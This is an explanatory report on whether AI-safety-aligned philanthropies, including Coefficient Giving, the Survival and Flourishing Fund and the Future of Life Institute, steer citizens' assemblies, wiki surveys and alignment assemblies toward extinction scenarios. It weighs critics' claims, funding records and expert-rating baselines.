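# Do safety-aligned sponsors steer public engagement on AI toward extinction scenarios?

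## What are these public exercises, and who are the safety-aligned sponsors?

A public engagement exercise on artificial intelligence (AI) is any organised effort to inform the public about the technology or collect their views on it. Governments, AI companies, universities, charities and polling firms all run such exercises. Some sponsors believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Critics allege that these sponsors use the exercises to draw public attention to that prospect at the expense of harms AI already causes. Whether the critics are right depends on what participants see and do, which varies considerably between kinds of exercise.

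### The kinds of exercise

The most demanding of these exercises is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, question experts, debate among themselves and vote on recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, treats assemblies as one form of "representative deliberative process". The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* gathered close to 300 examples of such processes, in which people met for at least a full day and often much longer. Governments also consult people in other ways, and the OECD's guidelines for officials list eight methods, including open meetings, public consultations and participatory budgeting.

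A deliberative survey keeps the assembly's learning stage but replaces the recommendations with a questionnaire. Participants answer a set of questions, study briefing materials (background text, videos and arguments that the organisers supply), discuss them in small groups and then answer the same questions again. The organisers report how much opinions changed. An ordinary poll has no learning stage. Respondents spend a few minutes choosing among fixed answers, relying only on what they already think and what they learn from the questions.

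In a wiki survey, participants vote on short statements and may add their own for later participants. Depending on the tool, they either agree, disagree or pass on each statement, or choose the better of two. The organisers write the first statements, called seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Software then ranks the statements or groups voters with similar opinions.

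"Alignment assembly" is the name that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, gives to a process that gathers public input on how AI should behave or be governed and ties it to a decision-maker. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to act as people intend.) The name misleads slightly, because an alignment assembly need not involve a lottery or a meeting. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots on its 2023 roadmap, and they have little in common beyond the link to someone with power to act:

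- With OpenAI, CIP used a wiki survey to rank the risks from language models that most concerned the US public.
- With Anthropic, it asked about a thousand Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and the two organisations trained a model on the result.
- Taiwan's digital ministry wanted to know how government policy should respond to generative AI.
- Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, asked how it should respond when companies train AI on works under those licences.
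- The remaining pilot polled policymakers from the White House's Summit for Democracy, so its participants were not ordinary members of the public at all.

Awareness campaigns address the public through advertisements, films and open letters, and may ask people to sign something, but they don't record what people think. A different standard applies to them because campaigners promote one view openly, whereas an assembly organiser who promotes one view has usually promised the members a fair hearing of the evidence.

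### Six points at which a sponsor can influence the result

Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which questions, options and evidence people see. In a hypothetical example, a foundation worried about runaway AI offers to pay for an assembly of forty residents in a small town.

The council had considered asking residents about the software that screens housing benefit claims, but the foundation will pay only for an assembly on advanced AI, so the town holds that instead. The foundation also prefers the question "How should government keep advanced AI under human control?", which takes the danger as given, to "What, if anything, should government do about advanced AI?", which leaves residents free to conclude that the danger is overblown. The briefing materials contain twelve pages on systems that might escape their makers' control and half a page on the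 benefits software. Four of the five expert speakers work on catastrophic risk, and residents could easily assume that opinion in the field divides four to one.

During the discussions, a woman writes a card about her brother, whose benefit the software wrongly stopped. The facilitator, trying to keep the group to its question, puts the card on a pile marked "other issues", where it stays. This is moderation of contributions. In a wiki survey, the equivalent is rejecting a participant's statement or merging it into another. At the end, thirty-four residents vote for a right to human review of automated decisions and twenty-three for an international halt to the largest AI projects. The organisers write the final report and lead with the halt on its first page.

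Nobody involved lied or miscounted a vote, and every choice has an innocent explanation. A sponsor who thought talk of extinction was nonsense could also have used the same six points to keep it out of the discussion.

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* give standards for judging some of this. Organisers should phrase the task as a neutral question in plain language. Participants should have a wide range of accurate and relevant evidence, and should be able to question the speakers, including experts and advocates they have chosen. Choosing some of the speakers would probably have helped the forty residents most, since the sponsor would not then have controlled the whole expert list.

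Not every exercise has all six points. A poll has no experts and no contributions to moderate, so a sponsor can influence it only through the topic, the wording and the write-up. In a wiki survey, the seed statements serve much the same purpose as briefing materials in other exercises, although participants can dilute them by adding their own.

The invented town also illustrates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that the foundation holds a view about AI, is public knowledge. The second is that this view shaped the materials, which an outsider could check by reading the twelve pages. The third, that the materials changed what the residents concluded, is much harder to establish, because twenty-three people might have voted for a halt anyway. Testing it would require a comparable group that received a different briefing, or at least a record of what the residents thought beforehand.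 A "framing effect" is a change in people's answers that comes from how a matter is presented, with the facts unchanged. Researchers normally test for it by giving different versions to randomly formed groups.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the funders

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and to direct donations and careers towards them. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the donors and organisations that work against extreme AI risk, that a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. They trace the movement's philosophy to utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce. The movement's donors fund malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare as well as work on AI.

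Many effective altruists also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do now. The argument is partly arithmetic. If a hundred billion people could live in centuries to come provided humanity survives, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, a hundred thousand lives, more than most charities can hope to save. Critics object to the size of the imagined population and to the guesswork in the probability. But people who reject longtermism can still fear AI if they think there is a serious chance of disaster within twenty years, because it would threaten the eight billion people alive today. The fear also predates effective altruism. Campos and Schiff recount that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to hasten human-level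 AI, turned to its dangers in 2005, six years before effective altruism had its name.

For that reason, "safety-aligned sponsor" is a better term than "effective altruist funder". It covers any funder or organiser whose stated priorities include preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, whatever it calls itself. Three such sponsors matter most for public engagement.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these sponsors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, puts its giving in this field at $409 million for 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, while the public grants database omits some very large AI grants, including one for $160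 million. Nearly all the organisation's early money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation worked mainly as outsourced staff for that foundation for most of its history.

AI is one of more than a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had funded AI safety since 2015. It chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much additional money could achieve. A funder that looks for neglected problems will pass over a serious one if it thinks that others are paying for it, so a short list of grants on biased algorithms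 does not by itself show indifference to them. However, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, which describes its AI fund, states that the priority is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, whether from misuse, drastic social change or loss of control. Coefficient Giving is also open about its ties to effective altruism and invites applications for events on the subject.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and has few staff of its own. It describes itself as a "virtual fund" in which a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants, guided but not bound by the donors' priorities. Of the $34.33 million it allocated in 2025, about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its main round for 2026 came to roughly $63 million.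 Manifund records that Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor and supplied $29 million of that, so the funders begin to overlap.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several effective altruist groups, but it states its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. It also runs separate "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks, with assessors who specialise in those values. Its *S-Process Tracks* calls AI an extinction-level threat, citing leading experts, and warns on the same page that AI may let the powerful push its burdens onto people who are already disadvantaged. The Freedom track was the largest in 2026, at $31 million, compared with $8 million for Fairness. These totals don't show how much went to present harms, because assessors from all the tracks consider every eligible application.

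The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, both campaigns and makes grants. It is funded mainly by a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin and takes no money from AI companies or governments. In *Finances*, the institute reports spending $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The list of 2025 grants on its website, as Manifund summarises it, adds up to only $7.1 million, so it omits most of the grant money.

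The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* also deny any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, the labels its critics most often apply to it, and say that AI is already "destroying lives today" through addiction, psychological harm and autonomous weapons. The institute does have past links to these movements. Tallinn has sat on its board since the beginning, and Open Philanthropy made it four general-support grants between 2017 and 2020, totalling $626,000, a small sum beside its present budget. The denial seems fair as a statement about membership and money, but the institute is safety-aligned because of its stated aim of averting a catastrophe from uncontrollable superintelligence, which the denial doesn't affect.

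### Catastrophic risk and present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on the dangers of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) start from this dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, and describe the two stereotypes it produced, which they call "Alignment" and "Ethics", in order to challenge them.

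They find a real disagreement behind the stereotypes, much of it about how likely AI is to escape human control. Those who put catastrophic risk first generally think that, if development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Those who put present harms first (biased decisions, fraud, surveillance, misinformation) tend to regard this as impossible, or negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten would consider a public that has never heard of the danger badly informed, while someone who puts it at zero would think that warning people wastes their time and may help AI companies by making their products sound so powerful.

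The two groups also differ in their values, so two people could agree on every probability and still rank the problems differently. Bristow and colleagues associate the first group with utilitarian thinking, which counts everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and the second with the egalitarian view that the people who bear the heaviest burdens have the strongest claim.

Even so, many in the field reject the division. Both groups distrust the technology companies' own assurances, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of what goes wrong, and back many of the same regulations. The usual terms are also misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination, labelled "near-term" problems, will persist for the foreseeable future, while loss of control, labelled "long-term", may do serious damage within a decade. Reserving "safety"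 for extinction implies that a biased police system does not threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. Campos and Schiff use the two-group picture but warn that it mischaracterises many of the people and organisations in it.

The overlap makes it hard to count how much of each kind of risk participants saw. A voice-cloning scam is a present harm and an AI takeover is a catastrophic risk, but a briefing page about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids could reasonably count as either. Classifying all such pages as catastrophic risk will make a sponsor look more focused on catastrophe than classifying them all as present harms.

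## Who makes the accusation, and what exactly do they allege?

The accusers include AI ethics researchers, a European digital rights group, a communication scholar and two people inside the academic field that studies threats to humanity's survival. More recently, investors and officials who want less regulation of AI have joined them. Between them they make four claims:

- A few donors' money buys the agenda.
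- Talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms.
- Public exercises give a democratic appearance to a view that the sponsor had already settled on.
- Talk of extinction serves the AI companies.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, a donor might buy influence over an agenda and then use that influence against the AI companies. Most of the critics make two or three of the claims at once, and hardly any are referring to public engagement exercises.

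### Money and the agenda

The best-documented case concerns congressional staff. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) examined the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. By autumn 2023, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

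Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the funder played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursues no particular policy goals and does not select for belief in long-term risks. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The congressional offices said that Young's fellow had little to do with AI policy and that a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

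A safety-aligned funder paid for people with access to lawmakers, and was at first interested in applicants who shared its concerns. Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the same programme in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch. They point out that the fellowship placed Max Katz with Heinrich in 2022 and that Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI, and they call this proof of a direct channel of influence. It proves access, but the order of events doesn't show whether Katz changed Heinrich's mind about anything.

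Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes the argument about money on a larger scale. In *2024*, a review of that year published by Techdirt, she estimated effective altruist funding for work on AI and extinction at $1.6 billion, spread over hundreds of organisations, and called the result a top-down movement with no grassroots. About two-fifths of that total is the $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received by converting a cryptocurrency donation, which is far more than the institute spends on reaching the public. The total also includes about $780 million from Open Philanthropy, some of it from budget lines for global catastrophic risks in general, which Weiss-Blatt regards as AI safety funding under another name.

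Her other evidence is old forum posts. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* she quotes prominent effective altruists who, mostly between 2011 and 2018, advised one another to talk about global poverty in public and leave AI for committed members. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported charities working on AI risk, wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The posts are good evidence that some people in the movement fitted the message to the audience. But they count against the accusation at issue here, because these people wanted the public to hear less about extinction. Anyone who uses the posts to explain a public event about AI takeover has to show that the strategy later reversed, when it did, and who made that decision.

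Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised existential risk research from within, in a paper that faulted its methods and narrow range of values. In her post *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer wrote that the paper went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers. She said some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, mostly because they feared that Open Philanthropy or other funders would take offence. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

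The funders answered in the comments. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to find money for critical work. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that anyone who had warned the pair about upsetting funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said the organization wanted to pay for critiques. Other readers thought the paper was badly argued, which would explain some of the hostility.

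Cremer and Kemp's account is probably the most useful for understanding public engagement exercises, because it describes influence that doesn't require the funder to do anything. An organiser who hopes for a second grant writes the briefing he imagines the funder would like. A sincere assurance from the funder that it welcomes disagreement doesn't fully solve the problem, because the organiser may not believe it. This kind of influence is also the hardest to prove, since it leaves no letter or contract behind.

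### Catastrophe and the crowding out of present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She expected it to draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said the two kinds of risk compete because Congress seldom finds time for technology and may have only one chance to legislate. A spokesperson for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, responded that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside the others.

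Venkatasubramanian's argument fits a citizens' assembly fairly well, because an assembly has a fixed number of hours and any time spent on runaway AI can't be spent on welfare software. The argument fits public opinion less well, because a person can start worrying about one danger and still worry about another. Only experiments can settle how often that happens.

Loi and colleagues offer a philosophical reason to expect crowding out. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) the sole focus. They criticise the longtermist calculation in which even a small chance of saving a vast future population outweighs any present harm. Human rights are outweighed in this calculation because nobody can express them as a very large number. They also complain that the probabilities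 are personal opinions, collected by polling experts, and that the calculation favours short causal chains. Longtermists give much less attention to a slower route to disaster, in which rights violations could weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat.

This is a fair objection to a strict longtermist, but it does not apply to someone who fears for people living today. It also fits the largest funder poorly, because a donor who took the calculation literally would not still be paying for malaria nets. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety but give no figure for work on present harms, so a reader cannot tell whether that work shrank or grew, or whether it would otherwise have received the money.

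In their 2024 essay *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace seven overlapping ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for these ideologies, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideas inspire both the race to build AGI and the fear of it. They would prefer engineers to build testable systems with a defined purpose. Their evidence is intellectual history, which bears on why certain donors find AGI so absorbing. It doesn't show what any sponsor presented to the public, or whether the donors are wrong about the danger, since a belief with disreputable origins can still be true.

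James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is the critic to read on how the focus on extinction affects law. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he observes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models, and that Britain built a taskforce around extreme and hypothetical risks. Meanwhile, software already monitors warehouse workers' movements and automatically dismisses those who fall behind. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also argues, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks. O'Sullivan's examples show governments paying attention to future systems, but he gives no case in which a protection for those warehouse workers failed because legislators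 were busy with superintelligence. He also concedes that the European Union's AI Act attempts to regulate present harms.

### Public exercises as democratic cover

Direct accusations about public engagement are rare. None of the critics discussed so far accuses a safety-aligned sponsor of rigging a specific citizens' assembly, alignment assembly or wiki survey. Several want more public participation. O'Sullivan recommends giving citizens' assemblies real authority over whether a town adopts facial recognition or predictive policing, AlgorithmWatch calls its own approach participatory, and Cremer wanted "bottom-up control" over how effective altruist money is spent.

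Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, summarised Weiss-Blatt's charge that two advocacy groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, ran surveys to learn which stories best convince people that AI will cause human extinction. The groups reportedly found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Political campaigns of every kind do this sort of message testing to learn how to persuade. It becomes deceptive if a group later publishes the answers as a neutral measurement of public opinion. An organiser who used the same findings to write an assembly's briefing would break a promise to the members.

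Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a related suspicion that effective altruist money had influenced the extinction questions in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The respondents were AI researchers, not the public. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey to find out whether researchers take the danger seriously.

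Other complaints concern journalism fellowships (Dossier, *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*) or the video makers whom safety groups have recruited to warn their audiences (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that a documentary placed Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky as though their opinions carried equal weight. An assembly that invited one speaker from each camp would attract the same criticism. Someone who considers one side baseless will see an evenly split panel as biased, so "balance" can't serve as the test until people agree on what the panel should reflect.

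The claim about democratic cover is therefore an inference. It assumes that a funder willing to pay for congressional fellows and videos would probably try to influence an assembly too. That is a decent reason to investigate, but none of these critics supports the claim with a briefing book, a list of seed statements or the record of a rejected contribution. A sponsor with a settled view could also run an honest exercise, provided that participants can reject the view and the sponsor publishes the result when they do.

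### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes this claim most sharply. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives point to a much larger future danger. His evidence is mostly about timing. European and American policy documents before 2023 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of extinction and praising American companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

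Loi and colleagues argue that superintelligence threatens no company's profits, because either it stays under control and business continues, or it kills everyone and profits no longer matter. They say a rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots, by comparison, could cost companies money next year. Raji adds that a licensing system for advanced AI, which several safety advocates favoured in 2023, would suit the few companies able to comply with it.

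Open Philanthropy has personal and financial ties to AI companies. Politico reported that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021, that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said any returns on his investment would go back into philanthropy. Levine argued that rules aimed at the largest models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, which Venkatasubramanian and others disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to introduce it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said it "looks like picking winners".

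Whether extinction warnings benefit AI companies depends largely on which policy follows. Licensing may protect companies that already have a licence, but it is much harder to see how a halt to large training runs would protect them, and some safety-aligned campaigners now ask for a halt. Relations between OpenAI and safety campaigners have also soured. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections* (2026). PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* relays an allegation that OpenAI probably backs a website hostile to safety campaigners, though PauseAI campaigns for a halt and is not neutral. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing development, according to Fortune (2026).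 They would have had little reason to sign it if their companies profited from the warnings.

None of this refutes Kayser-Bril's account of what executives were doing in 2023. A company can welcome claims that its product is immensely powerful and still fight the people who want to stop it. But his evidence concerns executives, whose motives are weak evidence of the motives of a foundation that takes no money from AI companies.

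### The same charge from the industry's allies

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion of effective altruist money. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt's research. He also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum share this view, and that the organisation supports nonpartisan work on both.

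The comparison with China proves very little, because the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could explain the gap without any grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point to Roytburg: most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. Weiss-Blatt herself has written, in an item listed by Reletter, that the extinction narrative "failed to resonate with the public". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public and that nearer harms raised more concern. If that is right, Sacks can't also be right that the same warnings turned the country against AI. According to Fortune, American opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way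 split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, but people can object to a data centre without having any opinion on superintelligence.

Sacks wants little or no regulation and AlgorithmWatch wants firmer regulation of systems already in use, so they would disagree about how to fix a slanted assembly. AlgorithmWatch would replace the session on runaway AI with one on discrimination, while Sacks would presumably want less discussion of any harm. Weiss-Blatt is closer to Sacks on policy, since she opposes strict licensing and limits on openly released models. Her motives don't make her figures wrong, but they do mean that she might not be satisfied by an exercise with plenty of material on bias and fraud, which would satisfy AlgorithmWatch.

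### What steering would look like in a document

Most critics base the accusation on money, personal connections or the order of events. Anyone testing it against a public exercise has to say beforehand how the contents of the exercise's documents would differ depending on whether the accusation is true.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money buys the agenda | The grant terms fix the question, or drafts change after the funder comments | The organisers chose the question before they had the grant |
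| Catastrophe crowds out present harms | Extinction and loss of control fill more of the briefing, speaking time or seed statements than a fair baseline would give them | Present harms get at least their baseline share, and participants' own statements about them survive moderation |
| The exercise lends democratic cover | The question assumes the danger, and no option allows participants to dismiss it | Participants can reject the sponsor's view, and the sponsor publishes the result if they do |
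| Extinction talk serves AI companies | The options on offer would mainly protect large developers | The options include halts, liability or limits that large developers oppose |

Extinction should be counted separately from other catastrophic risks, because a page on AI-assisted cyberattacks isn't evidence that a sponsor pushed extinction scenarios. A page that could fit under either present harms or catastrophic risk should be counted each way in turn. If the conclusion changes, the document can't be used to settle the question.

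### Three baselines

A briefing that gives 40% of its pages to catastrophic risk may give it too much or too little space, depending on the standard used. The briefing could be judged against expert ratings, the public's own priorities or public engagement exercises with other sponsors, and each points to a different answer.

The best recent source for expert ratings is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks that they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years.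 "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the five most severe risks were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
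| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks, so their order means little. A briefing that followed these ratings would include a good deal about catastrophe, since the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. It would also devote about as much space to false information and concentrated power as to dangerous capabilities. AI that pursues goals in conflict with its makers' intentions, the usual starting point of an extinction scenario, was not among the top five for severity, although the experts put its chance of catastrophic harm at roughly 17%.

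Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick the three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Nearly three-quarters of the panel left even the most common choice off their lists, so these results don't support an organiser who tells participants that "experts agree" on the greatest danger from AI.

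The study is an imperfect test of this accusation. Extinction was not one of the 24 risks and appears only at the far end of the catastrophic level, which begins at a million deaths, so a high rating is not an endorsement of an extinction scenario. Of 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers do. More of the panel claimed expertise in AI with conflicting goals (125) than in unfair discrimination (100) or environmental harm (34). The contributing authors include staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of the Future of Life Foundation, an offshoot of the Future of Life Institute. They are a handful among many, but a suspicious critic could say that some of the accused helped produce the study used to judge them. An Australian bank paid for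 the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers state that it had no influence on the results.

Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation whose surveys in the United States found growing apprehension about AI. A leading fear was that it would erode basic human abilities. An assembly that followed the public's priorities would be briefed more on everyday life and less on weapons. Those priorities are a good standard for judging whether an agenda belongs to the participants, but a poor one for judging whether a briefing is accurate, because people learn of some dangers only when somebody tells them. Safety-aligned sponsors give this as their reason for holding the exercise.

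Neither standard can isolate the sponsor's effect. That requires a comparison with similar exercises funded by governments, companies or universities. If a government's assembly and a safety-aligned foundation's assembly spend the same share of their programmes on loss of control, the foundation's money probably does not explain that share. Good matches are hard to find because exercises differ in country, length, purpose and date. An organiser writing a briefing in 2026 has much more capable AI systems to describe than one who wrote in 2023. Other sponsors also have interests, and an AI company may prefer participants to discuss how chatbots should behave rather than companies' liability.

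## Which public engagement projects have had safety-aligned money?

Public records show who paid for some exercises more clearly than others. CIP, which runs the alignment assemblies, has taken money from two safety-aligned funders and from foundations better known for their work on inequality and health. No safety-aligned funding has come to light for Connected by Data's citizen panel, Meta's forums or the University of Maryland's surveys. Nearly all the known safety-aligned money can be traced to one donor, Jaan Tallinn.

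### The Collective Intelligence Project

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked a thousand Americans what would make AI safe for the public. In its report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), CIP thanks five funders: the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder), OneProject, the Amaranth Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only the last is clearly safety-aligned. OpenAI is not on the list, but it agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant sending the poll to some ChatGPT users, attending a roundtable with six participants and responding to the findings.

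Websites that collect grant data show two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), of $300,000 and $500,000. The fund's own list includes a third, of $500,000, and gives Tallinn as the source of all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) and the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) each record one more grant to CIP.

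| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $300,000 | General support |
| June 2023 | Ford Foundation | $100,000 | Core support |
| October 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | The alignment assemblies |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000 | Global Representation/Constitutions Project |

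The two $500,000 entries are separate grants, although the same list shows an identical $100,000 grant to another recipient twice. The $500,000 grants have different purposes, and one went to CIP directly while the other went to RadicalxChange, a non-profit that handled donations for CIP as its fiscal sponsor. The fund describes its figures as recommendations and warns that some grants may fall through for practical reasons. CIP thanks the fund in its 2023 and 2024 reports, so at least some of the money arrived.

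Safety-aligned funders account for $1.45 million of the $1.55 million in the table, or 94%. That percentage doesn't measure CIP's dependence on them, because the table has no amounts for Omidyar, OneProject, Amaranth or several later donors. Measuring it would require CIP's total yearly income, which neither of its reports gives. If CIP received $3 million over the two years, the safety-aligned share was about half. If it received $6 million, the share was about a quarter. The difference matters because a charity would find it much harder to offend a donor who pays for half its work than one who pays for a quarter.

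The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also has substantial donors that are not safety-aligned. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists Ford, Omidyar and OneProject again, along with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, and Google's philanthropic arm and its Jigsaw unit. The two safety-aligned donors listed are the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They are not fully independent of each other, since Tallinn co-founded the institute and, according to the EA Forum, the fund has given it $500,000. Coefficient Giving, the critics' main target, is in neither of CIP's lists.

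### Whether the money could have shaped the questions

The Future of Life Institute's grant is the most direct link, because it is the only one that names the assemblies. The institute published it on 19 October 2023, four months after the participants had voted, and CIP does not credit the institute for that exercise. The money could have influenced later assemblies, but probably not the June one, unless the institute had promised it well in advance. The institute's summary of the project is about finding out and acting on "collective values", avoiding disproportionate risks and gaining the technology's benefits, and does not mention extinction.

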